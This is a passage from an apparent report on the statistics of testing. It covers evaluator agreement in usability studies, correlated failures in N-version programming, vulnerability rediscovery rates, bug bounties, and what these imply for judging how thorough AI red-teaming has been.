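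The teams' freedom makes these figures hard to interpret. Critics objected that Molich had not controlled the conditions, and two teams that test different parts of a website will report few of the same problems even if both are excellent. But this explains only part of the disagreement, because on the tasks that most or all of the Hotmail teams used, around 70% of the findings were each reported by only one team.

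For CUE-4, 17 experienced teams evaluated the website of a New York hotel. They reported 340 issues, and 205 of those came from only one team each, including 61 classified as serious or critical. Nine teams ran user tests and eight relied on expert reviews, which could have explained the differences. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, compared the two groups statistically and found no significant difference between them.

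Shared material raises agreement, but not reliably. Sauro found a median agreement of 59% in studies where evaluators watched the same participants. In a later CUE study, evaluators received identical recordings of people using a removal company's website, and agreement was only 30% for one set of recordings and 31% for the other. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues included these two results in *Is What You See What You Get?* and put the average for controlled studies at 48%.

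Some of the disagreement may come from reports of problems that are not real. Lauesen and Musgrove estimate that a heuristic evaluation early in development finds around half of the real problems, and that around half of the problems it reports are false. Suppose two evaluators each report 10 real problems and 10 false ones, and the only problems they both report are 5 real ones. Their agreement is 5/35, or 14%. Without the false problems it would be 5/15, or 33%. An organiser who wants to estimate detection probability from agreement therefore has to remove false reports first.

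### Who decides that two reports match

Every agreement figure so far depends on how someone decided which reports match. Hornbæk and Frøkjær examined that decision in 2008 by having 50 novice evaluators match the problems reported in the evaluators' own usability tests, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human-computer interaction independently matched the same problems.

Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. In Sauro's table, it was 41% when experts matched the reports and 47% when student groups did. These percentages are close, although the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar and so paired different reports. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that matching is a key determinant of the evaluator effect, and they proposed an account of evaluator agreement that does not assume a correct matching exists.

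Even with an explicit rule for matching, which problems count as the same depends on the rule. *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008) reports a study in which 52 novices matched one set of problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One technique grouped problems by the similarity of their solutions, much as two software crashes might be grouped if a single fix would remove both. Another grouped them by what the application's owner should prioritize, and the other two used published classification schemes. The techniques produced different groups and different numbers of unique problems.

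For example, two evaluators, C and D, test a site that sells airline tickets, and each reports four problems.

- C reports that the calendar hides the return date, that the warning about an invalid date is unclear, that the site charges for seats without saying so, and that the total price appears only on the last page.
- D reports that the calendar does not show which date the user is choosing, that the site charges for baggage without saying so, that the total price appears only on the last page, and that the login button is hard to find.

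A strict reader matches only the reports about the total price. A second reader also merges the reports about seat and baggage charges into one problem, "hidden fees". A third makes both of these matches and also merges all three reports about dates into "choosing dates is confusing", which reduces C's count from four problems to three.

| Reader | Shared problems | Different problems | Agreement | Estimated total (Lincoln-Petersen) |
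|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 7 | 14% | 16 |
| Merges fees | 2 | 6 | 33% | 8 |
| Merges fees and dates | 3 | 4 | 75% | 4 |

Reading the same eight reports, the strict reader would conclude that nine problems remain undiscovered, and the most generous reader would conclude that none do. Merging two problems can also lower agreement if both evaluators had reported both.

Sauro and colleagues documented these decisions in a real case. Four researchers watched 16 recordings of people looking for a flight on an airline's website and wrote 119 reports. Removing duplicates within each researcher's list left 101, and merging similar reports across the lists left 61. The team then discarded 23 of these because they were suggestions or observations rather than problems users had encountered. Of the remaining 38 problems, 18% were on all four researchers' lists and 47% were on only one, nearly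 the same pattern as in the 1998 experiment. Any-two agreement was 41%, and it would have been about 36% if the team had kept the 23 discarded items.

It is unclear whether people match problem reports better together than alone. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) reported that when novices merged their lists in discussion, the number of problems fell and the severity ratings rose excessively, probably because novices are easily persuaded. In *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), 45 novices merged four lists either alone or with a partner, and the results did not differ significantly. An organiser can at least publish the matching rule, have two people apply it separately, and report both results.

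### Which lessons apply to AI testing

Matching reports is just as difficult in AI testing. If two testers persuade a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, one about dosage and the other about mixing drugs, it is unclear whether they have found one vulnerability or two.

The evaluator effect probably also applies to people testing AI systems, since they too can overlook a failure on the screen. A developer who hires several testing firms and lets each work in its own way nearly repeats Molich's experiment, and can expect long reports with little overlap. That variety is useful for finding problems to fix.

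The figure of 0.31 does not transfer to AI systems, because it is an average over the office programs, telephone services and databases of the time, among which $\lambda$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Nielsen and Landauer also suspected that problems are easier to find in a rough first design than in a later one. Red teamers often receive a system after earlier rounds of testing have removed its most obvious weaknesses, so a detection probability estimated in the first round is likely to be too high for the last.

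Rarity also matters differently in usability testing and red teaming. A usability evaluator observes ordinary users, a sample of the people the product is for. If only one user in a hundred runs into a problem, a small test will probably miss it, but it will also trouble only about one customer in a hundred. The problems a small test misses therefore tend to affect few people. A red teamer looks for ways past a defence on behalf of a developer who is worried about attackers. If one attacker in a hundred can find a jailbreak, that attacker can use it repeatedly and share it with the other 99.

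Usability test users and attackers also differ in effort. Law and Hvannberg's users spent an average of 46 minutes on ten set tasks and had no reason to continue afterwards. An attacker can choose the target, learn from each refusal and continue for weeks. A detection probability for red teaming is therefore meaningful only when reported with the time and skill that went into the campaign.

Nielsen could recommend testing with five users because the next test could catch a problem they missed, and because a missed problem usually only frustrated a customer. Neither reason applies to a developer who cites five failed attacks as evidence of safety.

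## Why independent testers miss the same faults, 1985 to 2012

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that testers fail independently, but keeping them apart does not guarantee this. In the 1980s, software engineers showed that people who never communicate can still fail together. This happens because a vulnerability that is hard for one tester to find tends to be hard for the others too.

The first evidence came from programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. A system with three versions fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers already relied on separately written programs in systems such as the wing-flap controls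 of the Airbus A310.

### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when such programs would fail independently. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programmers chosen at random, who never meet, both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

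$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{average of } \theta^2 = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be the square of the average failure probability. Variance in difficulty across inputs makes joint failures more common than that, unless every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other, 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing the first land tails makes it more likely that the conditions favour tails.

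The effect is small for the coins but can be very large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how $\theta$ varies, so they assumed a case they thought realistic. In that case, 99% of the inputs cause no failures, and the very hardest cause 10% of programmers to fail. The average program then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. But if one program fails, a second has about a 3% chance of failing on the same input, roughly 150 times the average rate. Bringing the whole system's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five under the independence formula.

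### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped make less ambiguous, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

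Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. This left 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran them all on one million more inputs and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the expected number was about 127. On 704 inputs, three or more programs failed, and the expected number was less than one. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The score in Knight and Leveson's statistical test was 100.51, and any score above 2.33 was high enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

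About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

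Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students attacked the result, saying that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming "casual", and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions of a flight-control program, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

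Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voting system fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Some of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the programs, while the four programs with the cosine mistake rarely failed together because of it. Counting identical faults therefore cannot show whether failures are independent. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

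The reply comes from one side of a bitter argument, but a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, replicated the experiment. It analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Every experiment in the dispute used students, so none shows how professionals would have done. Knight and Leveson thought students' errors might be more random than professionals', in which case professionals' programs would fail together more often.

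Voting still helped. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, or about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* later summed up the field by saying that using several versions clearly brings some gain, but researchers do not agree on how much. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs cheap to write, and people have begun to generate many versions of the same program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

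### From writing programs to finding faults

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to people who look for faults. Each fault takes the place of an input, and its difficulty is the chance that one application of a method misses it. If two people use the same method, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is again the square of the average difficulty plus the variance in difficulty. Assuming independence therefore overstates how well repeated use of one method works, unless all faults are equally hard to find.

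With two different methods, A and B, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance:

$$P(\text{A and B both miss}) = \text{average}(\theta_A) \times \text{average}(\theta_B) + \text{covariance}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the faults that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the two methods together miss fewer faults than independence predicts.

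Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. The analysis covers 27 code readers and 36 functional testers. One fault escaped only 15% of the readers but 94% of the functional testers, and another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the functional testers. From the miss rates for all 16 faults, one can calculate the share that a pair of people would miss:

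| Pair | If misses were independent | With the measured difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 18% | 24% |
| Two functional testers | 23% | 31% |
| One of each | 21% | 19% |

The readers did better on average than the functional testers, but replacing the second reader with a functional tester reduced the share of missed faults from 24% to 19%. The mixed pair did better in both programs, although the covariance was slightly positive in one. Sixteen planted faults are a small sample, and the percentages would surely differ elsewhere.

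Mixing two methods can find fewer faults than using the better one twice, if the other is too weak. But Littlewood and colleagues prove that if using method A twice would miss as many faults as using method B twice, using each once will miss no more than that.

### The inequality for *n* testers

The same reasoning extends from two testers to any number. If $p$ varies from one vulnerability to another, the chance that $n$ independent testers all miss a randomly chosen one is the average of $(1-p)^n$, and

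$$\text{average of } (1-p)^n \;\geq\; (1 - \text{average } p)^n$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve $(1-p)^n$ bends upwards, so the average of its values is never below its value at the average $p$. For $n$ above 1, the two values are equal only if $p$ does not vary.

In an extreme case, each tester has a 0.10 probability of finding any given vulnerability in one half of a system's vulnerabilities, and nobody can find the other half. The average detection probability is 0.05, so the simple formula gives a 5% chance that 59 testers will all miss a randomly chosen vulnerability. The actual chance is about 50%, because the testers will almost certainly find any vulnerability in the findable half but none in the other.

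A smoother example uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 9.5) also has a mean of 0.05. About a third of its vulnerabilities have a detection probability below 0.01, and a few are fairly easy to find. For a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, the average chance that all $n$ testers miss is

$$\frac{b}{a+b} \times \frac{b+1}{a+b+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{b+n-1}{a+b+n-1}$$

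With these values, the first factor is 9.5/10, the second 10.5/11, and so on. Each factor is the chance that the next tester misses the vulnerability, given that all the earlier testers missed it. The factors rise towards 1 because a vulnerability that many testers have missed is probably hard to find.

| Testers | Chance that all miss, if $p$ is always 0.05 | Chance that all miss, if $p$ follows Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
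|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 59 | 5% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |

The two columns are close for five testers but far apart for 59. After 59 failures, the next tester's chance of finding the vulnerability has dropped from 5% to 0.7%. About 3,700 testers would be needed to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. These numbers depend on the assumed distribution of $p$, and another distribution with the same mean would give different ones, but any variation in $p$ changes them in the same direction.

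### Differences in skill and differences in difficulty

Testers also vary in skill, but this does not make them more likely to miss the same faults, as long as the organiser selects them independently.

Suppose half of all testers are experts who find a particular vulnerability with probability 0.10, and the other half never find it. A tester picked at random then has a 5% chance of finding it. Each pick is independent, so the chance that 59 testers all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, as in the simple formula. Adding testers helps because each one is another chance to get an expert. In the extreme case above, which used the same probabilities of 0.10 and zero, the chance of a miss was 50% because every tester faced the same vulnerability, and more testers could not help if it was one that nobody could find.

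The protection disappears if the organiser hires the testers as a group. If half of all firms employ only experts and the other half employ none, hiring all 59 testers from one firm brings the chance of a miss back to 50%.

Most real testers are better at finding some kinds of vulnerability than others, so a varied group can find more. For example, half of a system's vulnerabilities might appear only in English conversations and half only in Portuguese ones. Each tester speaks one of the languages, has a 10% chance of finding any given vulnerability in it, and never finds one in the other. If all 59 testers speak only English, the chance that the whole group misses a vulnerability averages 50%. With 30 English speakers and 29 Portuguese speakers, it falls to 4.5%. Different methods and professional backgrounds help in the same way when they give at least one tester a realistic chance of finding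 the hard vulnerabilities.

Shared training and shared lists of known attacks have the opposite effect. Testers who work through a list have less time to look for anything else, so the average detection probability may rise while testers become less likely to find vulnerabilities outside the list.

Different backgrounds are not enough to prevent shared failures, however. Knight and Leveson's two groups of students were 3,000 miles apart, yet all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but their program still shared failures with one written by a student who had none. For red teaming, whether testers find different things difficult matters more than how different their backgrounds look.

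### Schmettow's correction

The formula behind the advice to test with five users also uses one average detection probability for all problems. Schmettow (2008), in *Heterogeneity in the usability evaluation process*, proposed a statistical test for whether all problems have the same detection probability, applied it to several published data sets, and found that they usually do not.

In Law and Hvannberg's data on the platform for teaching materials, some problems were easier to detect than others. If all 88 had been equally likely to be detected, about 20 would have turned up in exactly one session, but 41 did. More problems also turned up in many sessions than would be expected if detection were equally likely.

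In 2008, Schmettow proposed the beta-binomial model as a remedy. In this model, each problem has its own detection probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The Beta(0.5, 9.5) calculation gives the model's probability that nobody finds a problem. The model also gives the probability that exactly one person finds it, exactly two, and so on, so a researcher can fit the model to the observed counts.

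In later work, up to 2012, Schmettow used a different distribution for the probabilities and accounted for problems missing from the data because nobody had found them. For Law and Hvannberg's data, the single-average formula implies that 11 sessions reveal 80% of the problems. Schmettow's model gave an estimate of 56 sessions, with 74 problems still undiscovered. The 90% confidence interval for the number of sessions ran from 37 to 165, too wide for planning a study in advance. Schmettow recommended continuing to test and updating the estimate of what remains, instead of fixing the number of sessions at the start.

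The usability research company MeasuringU describes a simpler approach, which is to choose a target value of $p$ instead of estimating an average. An organiser might decide that the search must catch any weakness that at least one tester in twenty would find. With 59 independent testers, the chance that all of them miss such a weakness is below 5%, however hard the other weaknesses are to find.

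## How often a software vulnerability is found twice, 2005 to 2023

Software companies record who reported each vulnerability, so security researchers can study overlap on a much larger scale than experiments with inspectors or usability evaluators allow. They usually study rediscovery, in which someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party has already found.

Governments care about rediscovery because intelligence agencies and police forces use vulnerabilities to break into computers. The most valuable ones are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. An agency that finds a zero-day can keep it secret and use it, or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. Secrecy is safe for the public only if nobody hostile finds the same vulnerability. In the United States, officials weigh secrecy against disclosure in the Vulnerabilities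 Equities Process. Companies care because they need to fix a reported vulnerability quickly if others are likely to find it soon.

A famous case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that protected much of the web. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that nobody reported the flaw for three years, and then a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it separately within days of each other. This case alone doesn't show how likely a secret vulnerability is to stay secret, because that depends on whether the three-year gap or the near-simultaneous discovery is typical.

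### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities does any good. The usual argument for searching is that each fix leaves fewer vulnerabilities for attackers. If so, the rate of discovery in a given piece of software should fall over time. Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods, so he saw no clear sign that software was improving.

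Rescorla's argument depends on rediscovery being rare. If attackers would almost never have found a vulnerability a researcher reports, fixing it protects almost nobody, and the fix may show attackers where to look. When Rescorla announced the paper on a security mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that the analysis assumed a very low chance of rediscovery.

Ozment replied with data in 2005, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He counted the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited more than one finder. There were 14, or 7.69% of the total, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). Ozment warned that some finders credited together may have worked together, which would make the count too high.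 But the count is also lowered because a second finder has only a short time to come forward before the fix is public.

Ozment also estimated how fast the supply of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system was running out. A larger data set then showed that the decline began later and was slower than he had predicted. He therefore only partly answered Rescorla. Rediscovery was not negligible, but more than nine in ten of Microsoft's vulnerabilities had a single credited finder.

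### RAND's collection of secret vulnerabilities

Ozment could count only vulnerabilities that someone had reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the American think tank RAND, studied vulnerabilities that their finders had kept secret. Ablon and Bogart had access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Ablon told CyberScoop, in *Zero-day study*, that the collection was very similar to what a government might hold.

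Ablon and Bogart measured the share of these vulnerabilities that other people had found and made public. It was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% over the full 14 years. The average vulnerability lasted 6.9 years. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. Severe vulnerabilities did not have shorter lives than minor ones, and neither did those in more widely available programs (The Intercept, 2017).

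If a zero-day ended only when someone else discovered it, a constant discovery rate of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years. The actual average is 6.9 years, probably in part because a software upgrade can remove a vulnerability that nobody else has noticed.

The rate covers only public discoveries. Ablon and Bogart had no way to know whether a foreign intelligence service had found one of the same vulnerabilities and also kept it secret. Lawfare pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government secrecy worry most about this kind of rediscovery. An exploit seller also questioned the long lifespans, telling Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year.

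### Duplicate reports in four software projects

Herr, Schneier and Morris published a much higher estimate in the same year. They collected 2,679 vulnerability records from four projects, almost all of them rated high or critical, and counted those that at least two different parties had reported. In the revised version of their paper, the figures are:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties | Rediscovery rate |
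|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Android had 287 serious vulnerabilities on record in 2016. Other people would have found about 17 of them under the 6% estimate of the rediscovery rate, and about 63 under the 21.9% estimate.

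The rediscovery rate counts each vulnerability once, however many people report it. If ten people each report a different vulnerability and an eleventh repeats one of them, the rediscovery rate is 10%. If ten more people then report the same one, the rate is still 10%, although 11 of the 21 reports are now duplicates. A company's share of duplicate reports can therefore be very different from its rediscovery rate.

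Poor records can also distort the rate. Heartbleed is not one of the two OpenSSL rediscoveries in the table, because OpenSSL credited only the Google engineer.

### The revision and the fuzzing objection

The first version of the paper, from July 2017, relied on labels in the bug database of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. A critic at the security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) looked up the 468 Chromium records that the paper treated as duplicates. In the vast majority, Google's automated fuzzing system had reported the same bug more than once. The critic counted only those with an official vulnerability number or a reward as genuine, which left about 45 and would make the rediscovery rate 1.3%.

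An earlier post at CyberSecPolitics raised a similar objection to the Android data. Nearly all the collisions the critic examined were bugs that fuzzers had found in one media-handling library. Some official ID numbers also covered more than one bug, which made discoveries of different bugs look like rediscoveries.

Herr and colleagues accepted that they had misread the Chromium labels. They checked the duplicates by hand, kept only those from two different parties, and limited the sample to versions of Chrome that the general public used. Chrome's rate fell by about three percentage points to 10.8%, and further checks lowered Firefox's from 17.1% to 14.0%.

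They still counted a bug as rediscovered if Google's fuzzer and an outsider had both found it, because attackers can use the same tools. That is sensible for estimating the danger of leaving a bug unfixed. But similar fuzzers are likely to find the same bugs, so counting these cases overstates how often one person working by hand would repeat another's finding.

### Why the two 2017 estimates differ

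Different time windows don't explain why RAND's rate was 5.7% and Herr and colleagues' was 12.7%. RAND's window opened when the private group found a vulnerability and could last for years. The window in the vendors' records effectively closed when a fix became public, since people then had little reason to report the bug again. This shorter window should have produced the lower rate. The gap is wider at 90 days, when the rate was 0.87% for RAND, 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

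The kinds of vulnerabilities in the two data sets explain more of the gap in rediscovery rates. RAND's vulnerabilities came from specialists who wanted working tools for breaking into computers, and about 60% were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. The other data set came from open-source projects and included bugs that might be of no use to an attacker. Specialists may well find vulnerabilities that few others could.

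The counting rules also differ. RAND compared one private collection of vulnerabilities with those publicly known. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when any two parties, including the vendor's own staff and tools, found the same vulnerability. A rediscovery rate means little unless the report states who was searching, for how long, and what counted as a second discovery, so the two rates can differ without either being wrong.

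Neither study measured how often governments find the same vulnerabilities as each other. When hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, someone else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in them. Herr and colleagues mention this as a small clue, but they warn against treating it as a 20% rate because nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five were.

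### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

Atefi and colleagues used rediscovery to measure how hard vulnerabilities are to find. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, with data up to September 2022, and removed repeat reports by the same person. They then compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, whose users are mostly testers.

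| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a rediscovery | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| External reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues concluded that development testing removes many of the vulnerabilities in Chromium that are easy to find. Rediscovery was twice as common in stable releases as in development releases, but stable releases also had 6.5 times as many external reporters, who had 6.5 times as long to find each vulnerability before Google fixed it. If the vulnerabilities were equally easy to find, one would expect that much extra searching to produce far more than twice the rediscovery. The Firefox evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker, because its stable releases had more reporters but a shorter time before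 the fix.

The chance of rediscovery also fell quickly with time. For still-unfixed Chromium vulnerabilities, it was roughly $0.01 \times t^{-0.70}$ on day $t$ after the first report, or about 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of vulnerabilities easily and quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. One would expect this pattern if difficulty is shared, meaning that the same vulnerabilities tend to be easy or hard for everyone to find.

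Shared attention could produce some of the same clustering. Herr and colleagues note that when well-known researchers publish several flaws in one program, others may look there too. Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, had already criticised statistical models that treat discoveries as independent.

Internal and external finders reported different kinds of vulnerability. In Chromium, the most common type in Google's own reports was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, at 32.5%. In outsiders' reports, it was the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, reading or writing outside allotted memory was the most common type for both groups, but outsiders reported the most problems in the code that handles web pages, and insiders in part of the code that runs JavaScript. The differences remained when Atefi and colleagues looked at stable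 releases alone, so outsiders' focus on those releases does not fully explain them.

The result supports using both groups, though it doesn't show that either was unable to find what the other found. It also doesn't show whether the two together find what attackers find. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, the component that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports, but 18 cases are too few to support a strong conclusion.

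### What bounties show about the number of testers

Bug bounties bring in far more people than a company could hire. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. The rewarded vulnerabilities made up 28% of those listed as fixed in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. Most people who earned a reward earned only one.

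In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Within one programme, the frequency of a tester's $k$-th finding fell roughly as $k^{-1.85}$, so a tenth finding was about 1.4% as common as a first. Across all programmes, the frequency fell much more slowly, and a tenth finding was about 9% as common as a first. Testers who had stopped finding bugs in one programme often found more in others.

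Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person's skills and habits suit some of a system's bugs and not others. Once someone has found the bugs that suit them, they find few others, but a newcomer with different habits can still find more. The researchers therefore advise organisers to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping those who have already done well. Money is also a factor. Rewards rose with later findings, but not fast enough to offset the falling chance of success, and new programmes drew testers away from old ones.

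Across HackerOne programmes, the number of bugs found grew as the number of testers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many testers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. In Nielsen and Landauer's model of usability testing, doubling the number of people always less than doubles the number of problems found. But the HackerOne figure doesn't show that doubling the testers on one system would double the findings, because it compares different programmes, and a company with a large, faulty website may attract more testers and also have more bugs to find.

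The HackerOne data also cover only rewards, so they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Without data on those people, nobody can calculate the share of searches that succeed, which is needed to interpret a failed search.

Duplicate rates show roughly how often bounty hunters find the same vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. This fits the suspicion that serious vulnerabilities are harder to find than minor ones. But in Chromium, Atefi and colleagues found the most rediscovery among critical vulnerabilities, possibly because the highest rewards attract the most searching.

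### How much a clean search of a large system is worth

Low rediscovery helps an agency that wants to keep a vulnerability secret, but it also weakens the case for treating a failed search as evidence of safety. In the data of Herr and colleagues, 87.3% of the vulnerabilities that one party had found were not reported by a second.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains a particular weakness. A crowd like those in the data then searches for about as long as those crowds did and doesn't report it. If the crowd had a 12.7% chance of finding the weakness if it was there, the developer's estimate should fall to 0.873/(1 + 0.873), or about 47%.

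If a whole crowd searched and found nothing, that would be stronger evidence against a large number of remaining vulnerabilities. If 20 remained and the crowd had an independent 12.7% chance of finding each, it would miss them all only 7% of the time. Finding nothing would still be weak evidence against one or two remaining.

A single tester's clean search is worth much less. Chromium's stable releases had 1,297 external reporters over the period, but nobody knows how many were searching at any one time. If 100 people were searching while a typical vulnerability awaited its fix, and each was equally likely to find it, a rediscovery rate of 8.63% implies that each had about a 0.09% chance of finding it. It would then take about 3,300 independent testers to bring the chance that all of them miss the vulnerability below 5%. If only ten people were searching, it would take about 330. With a 0.09%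 chance of finding each vulnerability, one tester would find nothing 98% of the time even if 20 such vulnerabilities remained.

These detection probabilities are likely too high for vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Rediscovery rates cover only vulnerabilities that someone has found, and those tend to be easier to find. But bounty hunters choose where to look and may spend only an hour on a browser with millions of lines of code. A professional who spends weeks on one small part of it, or on one safeguard of a chatbot, could have a much better chance of finding a weakness there.

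## Comparisons of security testers on the same system, 2013 to 2026

Rediscovery rates combine findings from people who spent an hour on a program and people who spent months, often on different parts of the code. To find out how much testers differ, researchers have to give them all the same system, which few studies have done.

### Thirty reviewers and one web application

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 web developers to read the code of a small content management system, which is software for running a website. The code had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types.

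None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities. By the exact formula for null results, the chance that another reviewer of this kind would find all seven is at most 9.5%, with 95% confidence. This does not prove that the reviewers were poor. If each reviewer had an independent 60% chance of finding each vulnerability, only about 3% of reviewers (0.6⁷) would find all seven, and about 43% of groups of 30 would include no one who did.

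A group can find everything even if no member does. If a system has $m$ equally findable vulnerabilities, the chance that $n$ independent reviewers find all of them between them is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^m$$

At a detection probability of 0.31, nine reviewers are enough for a 95% chance of finding one particular vulnerability, but it takes 14 for a 95% chance of finding all seven. If some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, even 14 is too few.

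More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so an organiser could not have picked the best reviewers by experience. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion, and an organiser who penalises false alarms could lose real findings as well.

Another code-review experiment suggests that people often miss a vulnerability because they are not looking for it. Many developers who had overlooked one found it after the researchers warned them that it was there, though 60 participants still could not. In a positive control, testers who know there is a planted weakness may search harder than they would on an ordinary job, which would make the measured detection probability too high.

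### People and tools on the same code

Other researchers have compared different methods on the same system. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner looked for vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same web application. They read the source code by hand and ran an automated tool that attacks a running program without seeing its code. The two methods were complementary.

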